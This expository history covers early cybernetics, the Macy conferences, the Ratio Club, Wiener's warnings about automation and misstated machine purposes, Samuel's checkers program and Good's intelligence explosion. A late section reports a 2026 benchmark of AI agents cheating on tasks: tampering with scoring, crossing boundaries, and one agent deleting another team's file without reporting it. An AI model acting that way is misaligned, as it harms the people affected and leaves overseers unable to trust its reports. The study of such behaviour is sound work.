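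Researchers have since tried other versions of the test. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) uses 557 pairs of conversations from the San Diego data to test AI judges. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed in Finnish, in an experiment that 36 people completed in May 2026. The judge sent one question at a time to both players and saw their answers together. Speech seems harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified about 73 per cent of spoken dialogues correctly, compared with 63 per cent for the best AI judge.

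Wellyanto and colleagues asked whether a machine can imitate one specific person. They gave a language model ten years of one researcher's messages and had the researcher's friends and colleagues act as interrogators. When the model competed with a friend imitating the researcher, interrogators chose the model in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the real researcher, they chose it in 7 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance.

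## Did brain researchers and computer builders share a programme?

From 1943 onwards, Turing, Shannon, Wiener, von Neumann, McCulloch and their colleagues met in laboratories, hotels and a hospital basement, so they knew one another's ideas. A shared research programme also requires its members to agree on some problems, work on them with common methods and use each other's results.

### A cafeteria and a planned society

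Early in 1943 Turing spent about two months at Bell Telephone Laboratories in New York, studying equipment for scrambling speech. He and Shannon met over tea in the cafeteria. Secrecy kept them from discussing codes, so they talked about machines that might think. Carpenter (2018), in *A Meeting that Missed its Mark*, writes that they resumed the discussion in 1950, but they never did research together.

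The brain researchers started with a meeting on hypnosis and conditioned reflexes in New York in May 1942, held by the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, which sponsored medical research. Rosenblueth told the twenty scientists there about feedback and purpose, a year before he, Wiener and Bigelow published their essay. The anthropologist Margaret Mead was reportedly so excited that she didn't notice she had broken a tooth until the meeting ended. According to Malapi-Nelson, the talk let McCulloch make sense of loops of nerve cells that had puzzled him for years.

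When Wiener, von Neumann and Aiken invited people to their January 1945 meeting, they hoped the group would become a Teleological Society. Von Neumann spoke there about computing machines, Wiener about communication, and McCulloch and Lorente de Nó about the brain. Nobody formally founded the society, but after the war its prospective members joined the people from the 1942 meeting, and the Macy Foundation paid for further meetings.

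### The Macy conferences

McCulloch chaired ten Macy conferences on cybernetics between March 1946 and April 1953. The regular members included mathematicians and engineers (Wiener, von Neumann, Pitts and Bigelow), physiologists, psychiatrists, and the anthropologists Mead and Gregory Bateson. Shannon attended regularly from the seventh conference on. On the first morning of the first conference, von Neumann explained computers and Lorente de Nó explained nerves. In the afternoon Wiener went through the history of control devices, and Rosenblueth gave examples of feedback in living bodies.

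The original plan was for members to discuss theory at the conferences, test it in their own fields and report back. They met twice a year at first, then once a year to leave more time for testing. But they spent much of the meetings arguing. McCulloch remembered one member telling Wiener, "Don't stop me when I'm interrupting!" The group published no transcript until the sixth conference, in 1949, because McCulloch found the early recordings unprintable.

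One argument, over whether nerves are digital or analogue, lasted for years. McCulloch and Pitts had modelled a nerve cell as a switch that either fires or does not. At the fourth conference, in October 1947, members interested in psychology objected that people perceive shapes as wholes, much as they recognise a tune in a different key. They considered such perception analogue and doubted that a network of switches could explain it. In 1949 von Neumann sent a message saying that the brain had too few neurons to account for human behaviour by switching alone. McCulloch defended the model, and the discussion stopped when Pitts found an error in von Neumann's count of neurons.

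Ralph Gerard, a physiologist from Chicago, reopened the question in March 1950. He accepted that nerve impulses are all-or-none, but pointed out that hormones and other chemical influences on the brain vary continuously, as does much of its electrical activity. Suppose a cell has three inputs and fires only when all three are active. If a hormone slowly makes the cell more sensitive, two inputs will eventually be enough. The cell still either fires or stays silent, but a continuous quantity has changed the logical rule it follows.

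Bateson asked the group to clarify its terms because people were confusing "analogue" with "continuous". Gerard also complained that members had first treated their ideas as "as if" proposals but were now talking as though they were true. According to Malapi-Nelson, neither side won. Gerard had the better case, because other things in the brain may matter even though nerve impulses are all-or-none. Finding out how much the continuous part matters would have required experiments on nerves, which the conferences did not organise.

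The group also had trouble keeping people whose interests differed. Von Neumann, who had turned to the problem of reproduction, persuaded the biophysicist Max Delbrück to attend the fifth conference and hoped he would become a regular member. The whole first day was about language, and Delbrück never came back. By 1950 members were worried that popular magazines described them as a united group working to mechanise human beings.

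### The Ratio Club

In July 1949 John Bates, a neurologist at the National Hospital for Nervous Diseases in London, proposed a dining club for people "who had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared". Husbands and Holland's *The Ratio Club* finds some truth in this claim. Ashby had published on self-correcting systems in 1940, three years before Wiener and his colleagues did. In 1943 the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik argued that the mind predicts events by building small-scale models of the world. Craik died in 1945, and somebody later suggested naming the club after him. The brain researcher Grey Walter wrote in 1947 that Wiener's group thought much as Craik had, "but with much less sparkle and humour". Boden's *Grey Walter’s Anticipatory Tortoises* also treats the club as the core of a British tradition that began independently of the American one.

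The club first met on 14 September 1949, in the hospital's basement. McCulloch gave the opening talk, and the members' letters show that it disappointed almost everyone. Bates allowed no professors, because senior people might inhibit the discussion. When the zoologist John Pringle asked for a mathematician to "keep the biologists in order", the club invited Turing. It eventually had 21 members. About twelve were biologists, doctors or psychologists, and the rest were engineers, physicists or mathematicians. One member, Albert Uttley, was designing a digital computer at a military research establishment, but Turing was the only member then working on the Manchester or Cambridge computers.

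Ashby gave the club 28 topics to discuss, including whether random "noise" plays a part in brain function, which brain processes are analogue and which digital, and how to reorganise the Civil Service along cybernetic lines. An earlier list included the effect of alcohol on communication and control.

Members learned from each other. Philip Woodward, a mathematician who worked on radar, taught information theory to the biologists, including Horace Barlow, then a doctoral student. Barlow later argued that the nervous system recodes sensory messages to remove redundancy, the property Shannon had measured in English. He changed his mind about redundancy when new data did not fit, but he still saw much of his work "as flowing from those evening meetings". Club members also wrote 14 of the 22 full papers from a London symposium on information theory in September 1950.

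The club kept no detailed records, and *The origins of British cybernetics* warns that its significance is hard to establish from published sources. Attendance fell in the second half of 1951, mainly because members from outside London found the trips slow and expensive. Woodward had to use part of his annual leave to attend. Regular meetings ended in 1955.

### Ashby's homeostat

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) set out to explain how a nervous system that works mechanically can produce behaviour that suits its surroundings. He argued that a machine can do this by changing itself at random until it finds a change that works. He had already built the homeostat to demonstrate this, and the University of Illinois Archives dates its first successful test to March 1948.

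The homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The further a magnet swung from the centre, the more current its unit sent to the other three, and those currents pushed the other magnets. After a disturbance, the magnets returned to the centre under some settings, while under others each push made the next one larger.

A simplified machine with two magnets shows the difference. Let *x* and *y* be their distances from the centre, and suppose that at each moment

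*x*(next) = *a* · *y*(now) and *y*(next) = *b* · *x*(now).

Every two moments, *x* is multiplied by *ab*. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, pushing the first magnet 1 unit from the centre makes its distance grow to 2, 4 and then 8. In a second kind of feedback, a switch replaces *a* with a random value whenever a magnet goes more than 5 units from the centre. If the new value is ½, the distance shrinks from 8 to 4, 2 and 1, and the switch does not change *a* again.

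In the real machine, each of the four units had a stepping switch with 25 positions, which gave 25 × 25 × 25 × 25 = 390,625 combinations. Strix Research, retelling Ashby's account, says that he took the values from a published table of random numbers. To demonstrate the machine, Ashby reversed one of the connections by hand. The magnets swung out of bounds, and the switches stepped until the machine became stable again with wiring that nobody had chosen.

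In 1947, the psychologist William Hick was "not entirely happy" with the claim that random changes must eventually lead to stability. Ashby admitted that he had no rigorous proof but had little doubt that the claim was true in practice. The homeostat showed that the method could work with four units, but Hick's doubt is more serious for larger machines, because ten units would have 25¹⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion.

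The length of the search depends on how many combinations are stable as well as on how many there are. If each unit has an even chance of being right, and all must be right at the same time, four units need 16 trials on average, but a hundred need about 10³⁰. At one trial a second, this would take more than 10²² years. If each unit could keep its setting once it was right while the others went on searching, a hundred units would need only about eight rounds.

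Ashby recognised this problem and proposed that a brain consists of many small systems, joined loosely enough for each to settle without upsetting the rest. He tried to build a larger machine, DAMS, from randomly connected parts, but never developed it far enough to demonstrate his theory fully.

In 1952 Ashby showed the homeostat to the ninth Macy conference. Bigelow asked how finding a balance at random resembled what an animal does when it learns a maze. Ashby replied that Bigelow's opinion was as good as his own. This was a weak answer, because the homeostat does not get better at searching. Once its switches move on, it loses the old solution and has to search again if the old conditions return. Ashby had shown that a mechanism can adapt without a designer choosing its final wiring, but not how a brain builds on what it has learned.

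### Grey Walter's tortoises

Walter studied the electrical activity of the brain in Bristol. He could not build a model with ten billion cells, so he asked whether the brain's abilities might come less from the number of its cells than from the connections between them. Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* sets out his reasoning. Two cells, A and B, can be in seven states: neither is active, only A is, only B is, both are active independently, A drives B, B drives A, or each drives the other. For a thousand cells, Walter gave the number of possible patterns of connection as about 10³⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, which is roughly the number of patterns if each of a million possible connections can be present or absent.

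To test the idea, Walter and his wife Vivian built two small three-wheeled robots at home, Elmer and Elsie, and showed them to the press in 1949. Each robot had a light sensor that always faced the same way as its front wheel, and a shell that closed a switch when pushed. The two "nerve cells" were electronic valves that amplified the signal from the light sensor. They controlled two motors, one for driving and one for steering (Walter, 1953, *The Design of M. Speculatrix*).

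| Situation | Driving motor | Steering motor | What the tortoise does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Half speed | Full speed | Wanders in loops, scanning the room |
| Moderate light | Full speed | Off | Hurries towards the light |
| Very bright light | Full speed | Half speed | Veers away |
| Shell touches something | Alternates between half and full | Alternates between full and half | Butts, turns and backs off until free |

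These four responses combine in ways that look planned. While a tortoise is touching an obstacle, its valves feed signals back to each other and it cannot respond to light, so it deals with the obstacle before it goes back to looking for the light. It gradually pushes small boxes out of its way and may leave them neatly against the wall, although no part of the circuit is designed for tidying. It does not get stuck between two equal lights, because its rotating sensor detects one before the other. Walter concluded that the ability to choose does not depend on "any mysterious power".

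The tortoises also had a small lamp that went out when their sensor detected a light. In front of a mirror, the sensor detected the tortoise's own lamp, which went out and then came on again once there was no light to detect. As this repeated, the lamp flickered and the tortoise jigged about. Walter went too far when he wrote that a biologist who saw an animal do this could justifiably credit it with recognising itself. The robot would react in much the same way to another tortoise's lamp, and Walter himself had traced the effect to a simple circuit.

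Some of Walter's evidence is also poor. He recorded the tortoises' paths by fixing candles to their backs and taking long-exposure photographs. Holland points out that the candles were bright enough to attract the tortoises. In a photograph that supposedly shows self-recognition, the tortoise Elsie seems only to approach the reflected light, bump into the mirror and back away. In a BBC newsreel, one tortoise's response to obstacles did not work, and somebody had almost certainly disabled Elsie's steering so that it would run straight to the hutch where it recharged its battery.

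Walter admitted that these tortoises could not learn, and built a separate circuit to imitate conditioned reflexes. His main result holds despite the bad photographs. A machine with very few parts can behave in varied ways that are hard to explain from the outside, because much of the variety comes from its surroundings. But the fact that a simple circuit behaves like an animal does not show that the animal uses a similar circuit.

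### Paris, January 1951

A conference in Paris in January 1951, "Calculating machines and human thought", gave brain researchers and computer builders an excellent opportunity to combine their work. Its organiser, Louis Couffignal, was trying to build an electronic calculator. Carpenter counts about 270 participants, more than 60 of them from outside France, and 38 talks in three sections.

| Section | Some of the talks |
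|---|---|
| Progress in large calculating machines | Aiken on his Harvard Mark IV; Williams and Kilburn on the Manchester computers; Colebrook on the Pilot ACE |
| Mathematics and applied science for these machines | Van Wijngaarden on numerical methods; Wilkes on a year and a half of work with EDSAC |
| Machines, logic and the nervous system | McCulloch on brains and calculating machines; Wiener on recognising shapes; Ashby on the homeostat; Walter on the tortoises |

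Turing did not come. He was starting to study biological growth and waiting for Manchester's new computer. Colebrook seems to have been the only speaker who mentioned him.

Carpenter calls the third section "a mish-mash of unconnected talks" and gives several reasons why they produced no synthesis. Most of those present did not appreciate how much the stored program would change, and the few who did failed to say so. Wilkes described a library of reusable pieces of program, which only a stored-program computer could use in this way, but the proceedings record no discussion of his talk. Many speakers probably struggled with French. Researchers still knew little about the brain, and computers were experimental, so comparisons tended to be limited to switches and nerve junctions. Carpenter also thinks the conference lacked the clear thinking of Turing and Shannon about machine intelligence.

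The Ratio Club gives some reason to doubt that Turing's presence at the Paris conference would have changed much. He spoke to the club on "Educating a Digital Computer" a month before the conference, and the audience enjoyed it greatly. Ashby rarely missed a meeting, and he already knew Turing's view. In 1946 Turing had advised him to simulate his ideas on the ACE "instead of building a special machine", and had offered to help. Both men wanted a joint project, but the ACE was years late, so Ashby built the homeostat.

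Carpenter's point about the limits of both fields is therefore more convincing than his point about the stored program. Wilkes, Williams and Kilburn understood stored programs well, because they had built machines that used them. They had no particular need for a theory of the brain, and neurologists could not yet describe the brain's wiring in enough detail to program a computer with it. The conference helped establish numerical analysis in French universities, which was useful to the builders but had little to do with human thought.

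### A programme or a vocabulary?

The brain researchers and communication engineers came closest to a shared programme. They both used feedback and information theory, and Barlow's work shows that a biologist could get new hypotheses from an engineer's mathematics. Most computer builders stayed outside this exchange, though von Neumann, Bigelow, Turing and Uttley took part in both kinds of work.

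Even people who met regularly disagreed about basic ideas. Husbands and Holland (2012), in *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians*, quote McCulloch as saying that he and Pitts had been "treating the brain as a Turing machine". Donald MacKay, a physicist in the Ratio Club, was convinced that the brain was not a digital computer, and probably not an ordinary analogue one either. He also rejected Shannon's view that a single number can measure information, because he wanted to include meaning.

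Andrew Pickering suggests in *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010) that British cybernetics had its own aim. On his reading, Ashby, Walter and their successors thought of the brain mainly as an organ for acting in and adapting to a world it cannot fully know, and only secondarily as one for representing that world and reasoning about it. The homeostat and the tortoises demonstrated this idea, rather than being crude early attempts at artificial intelligence.

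Pickering's account fits the homeostat and the tortoises well, but the wider British group less well. The homeostat finds a stable setting without any description of what disturbed it, and a tortoise has no map of the room. But Walter traced the idea for the tortoises to a wartime talk with Craik, who theorised that the brain makes models of the world. Ashby wrote to Craik in 1944 to suggest a more exact mathematical term for such models, and Turing wanted to teach a digital computer.

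The Ratio Club members' interests had moved apart by November 1958, when the club held a reunion after a symposium Uttley had organised on the "mechanisation of thought processes". Nine members came. In his note, Bates listed Ashby among those absent "with expressed lack of interest".

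## What dangers did the founders foresee?

The founders disagreed about what their machines might do to people. Wiener refused to help with guided missiles in 1947, warned a trade union about automatic factories in 1949, and argued in 1960 that fast learning machines could get out of control. Turing and I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with him at Bletchley Park, thought machines might overtake people. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose program had learned to play checkers, saw little to fear.

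### The missile letter

A researcher working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the National Defense Research Committee during the war. Wiener refused and gave his reasons in *A Scientist Rebels* (1947), an open letter in The Atlantic Monthly.

Scientists customarily gave information to anyone who seriously asked for it. Wiener thought that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, doing so was no longer necessarily innocent. He believed that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had put "unlimited powers" in the hands of the people they least trusted, and that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. He wrote that guided missiles could serve only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would not protect civilians at home.

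Wiener also opposed official secrecy, which had kept even people on the same wartime project from talking freely. He admitted that censoring his own ideas while complaining about censorship might sound arbitrary, but he would not accept censorship in which he had no part.

The refusal was largely symbolic, and Wiener called his protest *pro forma*, because the government owned the paper and could hand it over. He gave up more by saying that he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". That January, according to Strand's *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*, he also made national news by cancelling a talk at a symposium on high-speed calculating machines because the military was paying for it. The New York Review of Books' *Norbert Wiener* says he went further and decided to have nothing to do with government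 or industry and to spend much of his time educating the public. He must have given up a good deal, since most of the money for computers came from the government.

Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in the Trotskyist paper Labor Action, called Wiener's refusal honourable at a time when most scientists were enjoying public esteem and higher salaries. But he thought it was of limited use, and conceded that some of Wiener's critics reasoned better than Wiener did, though their moral standards were lower. Later events supported his doubts about the refusal's usefulness. In 1948 Forrester's group proposed a computer to direct missile defence, and the Air Force later paid for SAGE.

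Forrester's proposal also shows that Wiener went too far in saying that guided missiles could only kill civilians, because a missile that shoots down another missile may save civilians. But Wiener's main complaint, that scientists who hand over a weapon have no say in how others use it, applies to defensive weapons too.

### The automatic factory

Wiener had tried to interest trade unions in automation before *Cybernetics* came out, without much success. In a passage from the book, reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he called union officials "totally unprepared" for questions about the existence of labour. They had usually gone straight from being workmen to being administrators, with no chance of a broader education. He described the moral position of people who had contributed to cybernetics as "not very comfortable".

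On 13 August 1949 Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, to warn him of what automatic machinery would do to factory workers. In the letter, published online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), he said he expected car assembly lines without employees, and disastrous unemployment if they were introduced while industry was organized as it was. He offered to back the union whether it tried to secure the profits from the new machines for labour or to suppress the machines.

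An essay Wiener wrote the same year, unpublished at the time, makes it clearer that he was not blaming the machines alone. He warned of "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if factories combined the new machines with the value they already placed on human beings. The quotation comes from Beyond THC, a website that reprints part of a New York Times article by John Markoff.

In his popular 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener predicted an "abrupt and final cessation" of demand for factory workers who did purely repetitive tasks. He thought farm labourers were safer because they had to cover a lot of ground and deal with varied crops and weather. He expected unemployment worse than that of the 1930s. In a newspaper report reprinted on the blog Afflictor, he gave "a rough estimate" of 10 or 20 years for the new tools to become established (1960 to 1970, counting from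 the book), or less if there was a war with Russia.

The forecast came true on time for some jobs. According to Harrington's *Statues of Daedalus* (1965), ten men could make as many car engine blocks in 1964 as 400 had made in 1954. Productivity across the private economy was also growing faster than before, but the change was far smaller. The table uses Harrington's growth rates to show how many workers could produce, after ten years, what 400 had produced at the start, assuming they worked the same hours.

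| Case | Workers needed after ten years |
|---|---|
| Whole economy at the 1909–1947 rate (2% a year) | 328 |
| Whole economy at the 1958–1963 rate (3.1% a year) | 295 |
| Engine blocks, 1954–1964 | 10 |

At the faster rate, all 400 people could keep their jobs if customers bought about 36 per cent more over the decade. Economists who dismissed fears of automation argued more generally that when workers produce more in less time, people have more money to spend, and what they buy creates jobs elsewhere. Rough Type's *Technological unemployment, then and now* cites the economist Lawrence Summers, who recalled that in the 1970s this was supposed to be the view of the "smart people". Summers later began to wonder about the opposing view, but according to the blog, the fears of the 1950s did not come true.

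Wiener expected the automatic factory too soon and was wrong about mass unemployment by 1970. Samuel (1981) wrote in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* that the factory Wiener had imagined was "still not fully realized". He added that computers were mainly used for storing and processing information, which Wiener had thought they could not do.

According to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020), Reuther tried to make replacing workers less profitable by bargaining for a guaranteed annual wage, because a company that must pay its workers for the whole year saves less by sending them home. He was less enthusiastic about the union federation's campaign for a 30-hour week at 40 hours' pay, since he doubted that Americans would use the leisure "intelligently". As factory jobs went on disappearing, he asked the federal government for job training and aid to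 distressed communities. These measures suited an economy in which particular workers and towns lost their living while employment grew elsewhere, whereas Wiener had prepared Reuther for something more like a second Depression.

### Turing's warning

In a talk in Manchester in about 1951, Turing said that once machines began to think, they would not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control, as in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. In a 1951 BBC broadcast, he said people might keep the machines under control by turning off the power at strategic moments, but would still feel greatly humbled as a species.

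Turing gave reasons why machines might become cleverer than people, but hardly any why cleverer machines would end up in charge. A machine could be clever without wanting power. Nine years later Wiener, who also started from Butler, explained how people could lose control of a machine even if it had no ambition. His main example was Samuel's checkers program.

### A program that learned checkers

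Samuel's checkers (draughts) program ran on an IBM computer. It looked ahead and scored positions using weighted features, much as Shannon had planned for chess. In 1959 Samuel described two ways the program improved with experience.

One method was to store positions from the program's games, together with the scores it had found by looking ahead from them. Suppose the program had once searched three moves ahead from a position. If that position later came up at the end of another three-move search, the stored score let the program look six moves ahead while computing only three.

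The program also changed the weights. It scored a position directly, scored it again by looking ahead, and compared the two scores. The second score was usually more accurate because it took account of captures that were about to happen. If the two differed, the weights were probably wrong.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, let the score be

10 × (extra pieces) + 2 × (extra mobility) + 2 × (extra control of the centre).

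The two sides have equal pieces, and the program is 3 ahead in mobility and 1 behind in the centre. The direct score is 0 + 6 − 2 = 4. Looking ahead, the program finds that it can win a piece and finish with a score of 14. The direct score was too low, so the program raises the weight of mobility, which was in its favour, from 2 to 3 and lowers the weight of the centre, which was against it, from 2 to 1. The direct score becomes 0 + 9 − 1 = 8, which is closer to 14. The real program based its changes on correlations over many moves.

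Samuel kept the weight for extra pieces fixed so that the program could not learn to favor losing pieces. He also had it play against a copy of itself. One version changed its weights during the game and the other did not. If the first won, the second took over the new weights. The program used 16 features at a time and could replace them with others from a list of 38, but Samuel had written the whole list.

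This was an early example of what programmers now call machine learning. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) described the field as a serious attempt to hand over difficult problems to machines. *Arthur Samuel and the 'Frontier of Automation'* (2021) quotes his 1962 essay on the general method, in which the programmer arranges an automatic test of how well the current weights perform and a way to alter them to improve performance. Samuel wrote that the procedure could be "entirely automatic".

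### Wiener's argument about purpose

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, set out to refute the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. He thought this belief made people assume that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. His argument against it has four steps:

1. A machine can do better than its designer at a task, and in ways the designer did not foresee.
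2. It may work so fast that people understand what it is doing only after it has finished.
3. People who do not understand what it is doing cannot correct it in time.
4. They must therefore make sure, before they start the machine, that it has the purpose they really want.

Wiener's evidence for the first step came from checkers programs. He wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, they could clearly beat the person who had programmed them. Their list of features was fixed, but people who had played against the programs found them original in tactics and even in how they weighted different parts of strategy. The programs were clumsy at finishing a game because they used one strategy throughout, when a nearly empty board calls for a different one. Wiener suggested a separate round of learning for the endgame.

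Wiener contrasted these programs with von Neumann's theory of games, in which each player prepares for the best possible reply. He argued that Admiral Nelson beat the continental navies because Nelson knew how inexperienced they were and did not waste time preparing for a perfect enemy. A learning program can likewise find out what works from the record of past games. This is a fair description of how the weights improve, but it overstates the contrast, because Samuel's program also prepared for the best reply during each search.

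The third step comes from feedback. Wiener compared people in charge of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but give no feedback. An off switch may work, as the patient's muscles do, but it's useless to people who don't know when to press it or who react too late.

Wiener's example from industry is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Although the factory runs exactly as programmed, the owner may go bankrupt from unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

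Most of the fables Wiener chose show how an order carried out literally can cause harm. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200, and his son's employer sends him exactly that sum as consolation for the son's death in the factory machinery. The father didn't include his son's survival in the wish because he took it for granted. Wiener meant the fisherman's genie from the *Arabian Nights* to illustrate the same danger, but it is a poor choice because the genie has vowed to kill the man who frees him, so the trouble comes from his own hostile purpose.

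The most serious case was nuclear war. Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would help decide when to fire missiles. The machines would have to learn from war games, because humanity would probably be gone before real nuclear wars gave them enough examples. If a game rewarded the wrong things, a machine might win on points but sacrifice the country. Suppose, for illustration, that a game gives 10 points for each enemy base destroyed and subtracts 1 for each home city lost. A plan that destroys three bases and loses no cities scores 30. A plan that destroys ten bases and loses twenty cities scores 80, so a machine that learned from this game would choose it.

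Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine should be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". The same difficulty appears when people work faster than the process they are part of. Science develops so slowly that fifty years are like a day in a person's life, so a scientist sees only a small part of where the work is leading. Wiener did not accept that it is always best to use new powers as fast as possible.

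The argument is strongest for actions that are fast and irreversible. It is weaker for the bottle factory, whose owner could cap unsold stock or have a manager approve each month's production. Wiener mentioned only getting the purpose right, but the first three steps also support slowing the machine down or restricting what it can do before somebody checks. The danger does not depend on great intelligence, since a simple controller can fill a warehouse. Intelligence increases the danger because a more capable machine can find more ways to satisfy an instruction literally, including ways that nobody thought to rule out.

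### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in the same journal, Science, in September 1960. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, and it does not possess a will. He argued that, apart from occasional malfunctions, a machine puts out only what someone has put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

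Samuel could imagine a program that rewrote its own rules, or a machine that designed a better machine. He maintained that it would still be carrying out human wishes, because it could do none of this until somebody had told it how. This is a good answer to the idea that a complicated program must eventually develop ambitions, and it applies to parts of Wiener's article. Wiener compared machines to slaves, for example, and argued that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together, since a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a duller Roman master. But a slave has wishes of his own before anyone gives him an order, and Wiener gave no reason to think that a machine would.

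But Samuel's reply does not answer the point about badly stated purposes. The bottle factory has no will. Its owner intended to make as many bottles as possible, and from that the factory derived the subsidiary intention of carrying on this month as it did last month. The war machine likewise derives its plan from the scoring rules. In both cases every intention comes from a person, as Samuel requires, but the result is still a disaster because the instructions left out something the person wanted, and a machine that follows rules cannot supply it.

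Wiener had already denied that machines have a will of their own. In a 1952 paper, which Samuel later quoted, he wrote that the machine's dangers were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". He was calmer then because he thought computers would remain much less complex than brains. By 1960 he had seen programs learn, and he took the same shortcomings more seriously.

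Samuel's own program also shows the limits of the phrase "nothing comes out which has not been put in." He put in the list of features and the rule for changing the weights, but he could not have put in the weights that beat him, because he did not know them. The phrase is true in the sense that the program and its games determined the result. But Samuel did not know or choose what the result would be, and people need to know what a program's result will be in order to intervene.

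Samuel allowed that large networks of artificial nerve cells, trained without anyone knowing their internal connections, might be an exception, because they could behave unpredictably and so be dangerous. He thought the networks of 1960 were much too small to be a threat, but said that if practical ones appeared, they would need closer study than he or Wiener had given them. The language models of 2026 are large trained networks of this general kind.

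In 1981 Samuel wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with automation, and that his fears had turned out to be largely unjustified. That was a reasonable judgment about unemployment up to then. Wiener's fears about control had been tested less, because most computers were still storing and processing information under close human direction.

### How often agents cheat

Researchers can now measure part of the gap between what people ask for and what they want. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents (systems that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision) cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that undermines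 it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. Like the wish for £200 in Jacobs's story, the request was fulfilled in a harmful way.

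The estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 per cent, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so small differences near the top of the table may be chance, but the difference between 1 and 60 per cent is not. The wording of the task can't explain it either, because all the agents faced the same scenarios. Some models are evidently much better than others at keeping to what the user meant. Wiener assumed a literal-minded machine and put the whole responsibility on the person who states the purpose. These results suggest that developers can take on some of that responsibility, though even the best model in the test cheated in about one run in 125.

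The score also combines two problems. Deleting the file looks like the kind of failure Wiener foresaw, because the request left out something that mattered. Tampering with the scoring system may instead be something the agent's instructions plainly forbid, and better wording would not necessarily prevent it.

### Good's last invention

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

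Good began his paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that one would be built in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but the rest of his argument does not depend on it.

Good's ultraintelligent machine can by definition design a better machine, but whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on how the improvements change from one machine to the next. If every machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as good as the first machine. If the improvement starts at 10 per cent and halves each time, no successor is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first machine. Good did not specify how the size of the improvements would change. Each new design would also take time, because it needs experiments, materials and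 a factory.

I. J. Good's condition that the machine be docile raises Wiener's problem again. People would have to ask the machine how to control it, then judge an answer from something much cleverer than themselves. Even a docile machine could misunderstand the request and give bad advice. Samuel's reply would not help here either, because a machine with no will of its own can still misunderstand what people want.

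## Why did computers stop being called thinking machines?

Good and Wiener worried about machines that nobody had built yet, but the first popular book on computers had told many Americans in 1949 that thinking machines already existed. By the 1960s the computer industry was selling "data processing". Researchers who still wanted to build a thinking machine worked in a new field, artificial intelligence, and did not consider an ordinary computer to be one.

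### Berkeley's giant brains

Edmund Berkeley left the Prudential insurance company in 1948 to work as a consultant. According to the Online Archive of California, he had helped found what became the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American computing society, and was its first secretary. In *Giant brains; or, Machines that think* (1949), he argued that machines can think by comparing them with people doing everyday tasks. He counted adding 12 and 8, reading a signpost and choosing a road, and finding 305 Main Street on a map of Kalamazoo as thinking. A machine can likewise add, choose a procedure depending on whether a number is bigger than 3, and search a stored list of city blocks.

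He defined a "mechanical brain" as a machine that handles information, moves it automatically from one part to another, and has flexible control over the order of its operations. Every computer meets this definition, but a desk adding machine does not, because a person has to carry the numbers to and from it.

To show how little the definition requires, Berkeley designed a machine called Simon, after Simple Simon. It could represent only the numbers 0 to 3, each stored in a pair of relays. It could add, negate, test whether one number was greater than another, and select one of two numbers. Its numbers behaved like quarter turns, so 1 + 3 made 0, just as four quarter turns bring a person back to the starting direction.

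Simon read its data from one paper tape and its instructions from another. Each instruction named the register (storage place) that would receive a number, then the register that would send it. To add 1 and 2, the data tape held 00 (the code for addition), 01 and 10, and the instruction tape held four instructions.

| Instruction | Code on the tape | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Input to C4 | 1101, 0001 | C4 receives 00, so the operation is addition |
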